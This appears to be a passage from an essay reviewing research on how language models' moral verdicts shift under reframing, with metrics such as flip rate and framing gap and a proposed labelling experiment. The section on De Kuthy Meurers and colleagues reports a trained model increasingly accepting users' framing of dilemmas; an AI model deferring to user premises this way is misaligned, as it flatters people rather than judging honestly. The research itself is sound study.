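Defenders of selective pooling can reply that the alternatives also rest on moral views. A builder who pools everything has decided that the ambulance doesn't matter, and one who separates everything for a model that gives advice has decided that the verb matters. Applying either rule to every case doesn't make it more neutral. This reply is right about models that give advice, but it is weaker for a model that only predicts what readers of each text will say, because the builder can then use separate labels to record people's verdicts without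 endorsing them.

Selective pooling gives the builder more discretion than pooling every framing or none. Someone who decides pair by pair can pool framings to hide embarrassing gaps between their verdicts, and keep the gaps that support a favoured conclusion. To prevent this, reviewers with differing moral views should settle the groups before anyone sees the verdicts. Publishing the groups, the separate verdicts and the reviewers' reasons would let someone with different views regroup the framings and recalculate every label.

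## Testing what a model has learned about framing

A model trained on any of these labels needs two tests. The first changes only the framing of a case and checks that the verdict stays the same. The second changes a relevant fact and checks that the verdict moves in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. Both tests are needed because a model that always answers 50% passes the first, and one that reacts to every word may do well on the second.

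Only a model that gives advice has to pass the first test. A model that predicts readers' verdicts should reproduce the human gap in both kinds of pair. In the second test, the human gap is only a guide for a model that gives advice, since people can overreact or underreact to a fact.

### Flip rate, framing gap and calibration

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes when the version changes. It is easy to understand, but a model that samples its answers will sometimes change its verdict even when a tester repeats the same prompt. Suppose it answers "permissible" with probability m₁ to one version and m₂ to the other. One answer to each version will differ with probability m₁(1 − m₂) + m₂(1 − m₁). Two answers to the same version will differ with probability 2m₁(1 − m₁) or 2m₂(1 − m₂). Subtracting the average of those two repeat rates leaves

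m₁(1 − m₂) + m₂(1 − m₁) − m₁(1 − m₁) − m₂(1 − m₂) = (m₁ − m₂)²

A model that reproduces the labels for case A changes its answer 58% of the time between versions and 42% when the same prompt is repeated. The 16-point difference is the square of the 40-point gap between the versions (0.4² = 0.16). An ordinary wording effect of 9 points adds only 0.8 points, so a flip rate based on single answers barely shows it.

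Taking the majority of many answers removes most of the random flips, but it counts a shift from 51% to 49% as a flip and not a much larger shift from 95% to 55%. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report *boundary mass*, the share of cases in which the model starts within a chosen distance of 50%. A high flip rate is stronger evidence of large shifts when few cases start near the boundary.

The framing gap, m₁ − m₂, avoids both difficulties. Its average across cases shows whether a framing shifts verdicts in one direction, and its average absolute value shows how far verdicts move, regardless of direction. The second average requires many answers per version because small samples inflate it, as they do with human verdicts.

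The third measurement is calibration per version, which is the distance between the model's probability and the human share for each version. It is needed because a model can match the gap between versions and still be wrong on both. For example, a model that gives 90% and 50% to the two versions of case C has the correct 40-point gap, but each answer is 20 points too high.

### How often rewording changes a model's verdict

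The largest set of measurements on everyday conflicts comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Four models, all since superseded, chose among five verdicts, such as "narrator at fault" and "no one at fault". Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common answer became the reference. Each model then judged 11 versions rewritten by a fifth model.

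| Model | Surface edits | Change of point of view | Added persuasion | Originals with any disagreement in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added one such as a remark about the weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of these edits is within the models' ordinary inconsistency, because the flip rate of 7.5% is below the 8.3% in the last column. But the last column counts posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip means that one new run differs from the most common verdict of three. If a post can receive only two verdicts, with probabilities p and 1 − p, three runs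 disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run differs from the majority with probability p(1 − p)[1 + 4p(1 − p)], which is between one third and two thirds as large.

On that basis, repeating the original would flip the verdict on about 3% to 6% of posts on average, and on only 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1. Surface edits therefore probably change some verdicts. Changing the point of view has a much larger effect, roughly 20 points above the corrected baseline. Retelling the post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and a first-person retelling without the forum's vocabulary flipped 21.3%. The changes were often important, since 58% of flips across all the rewrites changed whether the narrator was judged to be to blame.

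The format of the test affected verdicts about as much as point of view did. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of answers, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) changed 22.5%. Comparing two framings requires keeping the rest of the prompt fixed or averaging over several formats, as with human labelling forms.

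Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, report a higher average flip rate of 28.6%. They built a benchmark from 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting social roles, and give their main results for three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The reframings emphasised different values, described consequences in the short or long term, or made an option more vivid. Ordinary paraphrases changed about 18% of decisions on average, so the framings added about 10 points.

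For the moral dilemmas alone, averaged over the three models, nearly all of the added effect came from one kind of reframing:

| Reframing | Flip rate | Paraphrase only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on different values | 38.0% | 13.3% | 24.7 points |
| Short or long term | 15.8% | 14.0% | 1.8 points |
| Vividness | 11.7% | 10.2% | 1.4 points |

The flips under value emphasis also involved larger shifts in probability. For the Llama model, 33.1 of the 38.0 percentage points came from dilemmas in which an option's probability moved by at least 15 points. Under paraphrase, only 3.2 of the 14.3 points came from such dilemmas, so most of those flips were between nearly tied options.

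In this benchmark, Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model preferred, then applied the framing to favour the other one. Their flip rate therefore measures how often a model changes its verdict when someone who knows its first answer pushes against it. It probably overstates the effect of a user's arbitrary choice of words, and the paraphrases are an imperfect baseline because they push in no particular direction.

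This evidence doesn't show that framing affects models more than people, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes that question as unsettled. To answer it, researchers would have to give people and models the same versions and compare their framing gaps, because one model's flip rate and a difference between two groups of people are different quantities.

### Whether the rewrites change the facts

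A flip counts as a failure of the first test only if the two versions have no relevant differences. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but a rewrite can do that and still drop a relevant fact. One "surface" edit deleted the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, where those details could well affect the verdict. Some of the persuasive additions clearly supply evidence, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat that group separately.

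They also acknowledge that a change of point of view can alter the apparent intentions of the people involved, or the social distance between them. Besides changing the point of view, the first-person rewrites replaced the forum's usual question with "Am I at fault?" The paper describes the models' instructions as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another. If they were tailored, some of the 24.3% may be due to the instructions. The safest reading is that the four models respond strongly to a combination of changes that includes point of view.

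The value framings of Hwang and colleagues are harder to accept as neutral. In one of their examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Anyone deciding whether to censor the post would sensibly care which description is accurate. A vivid version of the option to censor also claims that censoring the post stops it from spreading. The reframing with the largest effect in their results is therefore also the one most likely to change the facts, so a builder could not label those pairs "irrelevant" without checking each one.

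Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, avoid most of this difficulty by asking 16 models whether they agree that someone "should" take an action and, separately, that the person "should not". Nobody can coherently agree with both. They tested 14 dilemmas and collected 30 answers to each wording. They count agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, and measure the effect as the difference between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across wordings. With two wordings, this is the size of the framing gap.

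Four small models disagreed 76% of the time that the action "should" be taken and 77% of the time that it "should not". Counting disagreement with "should not" as endorsement, they endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". This 53-point gap comes from rejecting both statements. A person who thinks the action is optional could do the same, but human coders found that opinion in only one of 198 responses. The coders also found that the agree-or-disagree format overstated genuine endorsement by 38%, so the true gap is probably smaller. Commercial models were mostly steadier, and removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the effect.

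A tester can also leave a case's text unchanged and put something unrelated in front of it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues preceded moral scenarios with short stories about things such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They excluded events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty. Unpleasant stories lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing the action that follows a moral rule by over 30% on average, even in clear-cut scenarios. But compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop for any model was just over 10%. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding any story at all, so a tester needs a neutral addition as well as the original text for comparison. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on two of the three sets of scenarios.

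*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* compares the content of whole responses instead of verdicts, and reports that irrelevant noise affected the responses' format and level of detail more than their moral content. So the considerations a model raises may be steadier than its one-word verdict, although similar considerations can support opposite verdicts.

### Whether verdicts move when the facts do

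Sauter and Schirmer tested how 22 models respond to changes that often matter to people. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. A *consequentialist* version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. An *emotional* version adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a *relational* version makes the hostages "your family".

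Their basic measure is *marginal action likelihood*, which they take from Scherrer and colleagues. It estimates how likely a model is to choose an action, regardless of how the tester asks. For each version, they used the same three question forms, 20 times each, with the actions in reverse order half the time. They matched each answer to one of the actions and found the share choosing action a under each form. If Z is the set of question forms, the measure is the average of those shares:

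p(a|Z(x)) = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z in Z} p(a|z(x))

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 80%, 60% and 40% of its answers to the three question forms, its marginal action likelihood is the average, 60%. Sauter and Schirmer calculate this likelihood separately for the original dilemma and for each changed version, then take the difference. If it is 60% for anonymous hostages and 70% for the family, the *contextual preference shift* is 10 points. This method applies selective pooling to a model's answers and assumes that the question forms carry no relevant information.

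Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models that strongly favoured following rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. A builder therefore can't assume that a model with a firm answer to one version will shift little when given another.

For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing one version of a dilemma. Their average shifts towards breaking the rule were similar in size to the models':

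| Change | Average human shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.3 points | 4 to 13 |
| Emotional | 10.5 points | 4 to 18 |
| Relational | 12.2 points | 5 to 19 |

Stated consequences had the largest effect on most models. In people, family ties had the largest estimated effect, but the intervals overlap so much that the order of the three effects is uncertain.

A model that matched people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily match their shifts. GPT-4o mini had the best agreement on the originals, at 65%, where agreement means that model and people both favoured breaking the rule, both favoured following it, or were both close to even. OpenHermes agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts correlated more strongly with the human ones for two of the three changes (0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). The two measures can differ because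 a model can match people on the original without learning how a change affects their verdicts, as would a model that answers 70% both before and after the ambulance arrives in Case C.

The evidence about individual models is weak, however. About 33 of the 132 people judged each of the four versions, so chance error in a single human shift is about 12 points. The consequentialist shifts varied across the 20 dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 11 points, which chance alone could produce. Even a model that predicted people's true shifts exactly would correlate poorly with such noisy measurements. A correlation over 20 dilemmas also has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 18 in the paper's main comparison do.

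A good adviser should also treat the three changes differently. Preventing further crimes is relevant, whether the family tie matters is disputed, and the screams add little to what a reader already knows about hostages. A model that copies the human response to the screams predicts people's verdicts well, but it may give poor advice. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much sensitivity is desirable and acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant changes as a control. Their experiment therefore covers only the second test.

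They also changed a model's sensitivity without retraining it. For Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the model's internal activity on each original dilemma from its activity on the changed version. They then averaged the differences into one direction, giving more weight to dilemmas where the verdict had moved more. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model processed a new dilemma increased the shift in its verdict, and subtracting it reduced the shift. Performance on general benchmarks fell by 1 to 3 points. A builder who used this method to suppress a framing effect would have to run the second test again, in case subtracting the direction also weakened the model's response to relevant facts.

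Framing can change how much a fact affects a model's verdict, as well as the model's overall leaning. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when models saw a scenario as an image instead of text, they responded less to whether harm was intended, and the difference between saving a child and saving an adult almost disappeared. A tester should therefore measure the effect of the ambulance under both "borrows" and "takes". It also helps to place the relevant fact in a longer story. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models were significantly worse than people at identifying morally relevant features mixed in with irrelevant details.

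### When one kind of consistency hides another failure

After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue about dilemmas, it changed its verdict less often when the options swapped places but accepted users' framing more often. The original figures came from the model's own scoring, but the second change does not depend on it, since a larger model's scores for the same responses also showed an increase, of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). The small model's tendency to side with the narrator of a post hardly changed, from 45.3% before training to 44.0% after.

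The contrast was starker when the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. Reversing the options changed only 2.1% of verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, the best result in the experiment, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, compared with 5.2% without the examples.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses whatever premise is easiest to find, which is usually the one the user supplied, but they did not test this explanation. They trained one small model, once in each configuration, and rewarded good arguments rather than consistency itself, so the results do not show that consistency caused the greater acceptance of framing. The results do show that a test of option order can miss this greater acceptance. The steadiness also did not extend to other tasks. When the trained model compared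 pairs of arguments, swapping their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

### A direct comparison of the label formats

No published experiment appears to compare separate and pooled labels on the same moral verdicts. The study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues is closest in subject, but their model learned from its own judgments of arguments. Demir and colleagues used a more similar method, since they penalised only some differences, but they studied race and gender.

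A suitable experiment would start with one set of verdicts from people randomly assigned to versions. The researchers would train three copies of a model on identical texts, changing only the targets: separate labels, fully pooled labels or selectively pooled labels. Each format would need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can differ. If the models learned the three original cases perfectly, their answers to the two versions would be:

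| Case | Separate labels | Pooled label | Selective pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| C | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 70%, 30% |

These answers only show that training worked. Selective pooling would also look best for an adviser on these cases, because the same relevance judgments would define both its labels and the right answers. An informative test would use new cases and have a different group of reviewers decide what is relevant.

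In new cases like A, with the familiar change from "saving" to "killing", the model trained on separate labels should show a gap close to the human one, and the other two should show almost none. A kind of reframing that was absent from training is a harder test. If training had varied only verbs and point of view, the researchers could vary the order of the dilemmas, and all three models might still show an effect.

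New cases like B, in which people give the same verdicts to both wordings, would test whether a model's verdicts differ when people's do not. A model trained on separate labels might have learned a general rule that "killing" lowers approval and apply it to cases where the word doesn't change people's verdicts. Models trained on either of the two pooled formats should make this error less often.

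For cases like C, the researchers would hold back whole kinds of fact, for instance whether the owner of the car had given permission. The model with separate labels should come closest to the human shift. The fully pooled model should shift least, but probably still somewhat, because its labels differ from case to case and it can learn from those differences that permission matters. The selectively pooled model should fall between the two, and the gap between it and the separate-label model would measure how much sensitivity selective pooling loses.

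Relevant changes often add a sentence, while changes of framing often replace a word, so a model could pass this test by learning to respond to long edits and ignore short ones. The test should therefore also include irrelevant added sentences, such as one about the weather, and relevant one-word edits, such as changing "with permission" to "without permission".

Two further comparisons would be easy to add. The first is to train a model on randomly formed groups of the same sizes as those in selective pooling, which would check that any benefit comes from the reviewers' judgments and not just from the amount of pooling. The second is to average the answers of the model trained on separate labels over several rewrites of each question, which needs no new training.

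The test would need 40,000 verdicts, with 200 new cases for reframings and 200 for changes of fact, each in two versions judged by 50 respondents. Chance error in the average human gap would be about 0.7 points for each set. The typical error for a single version would be 7 points, so even a perfect model would appear to make errors. The researchers should therefore compare the models' errors with one another and not with zero.

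If the fully pooled model responded to new facts as strongly as the selectively pooled one, pooling would do harm only on the pairs that a builder had wrongly merged. If averaging over rewrites matched selective pooling on both tests, a builder could train on separate labels and wait to judge relevance until someone asked for advice.
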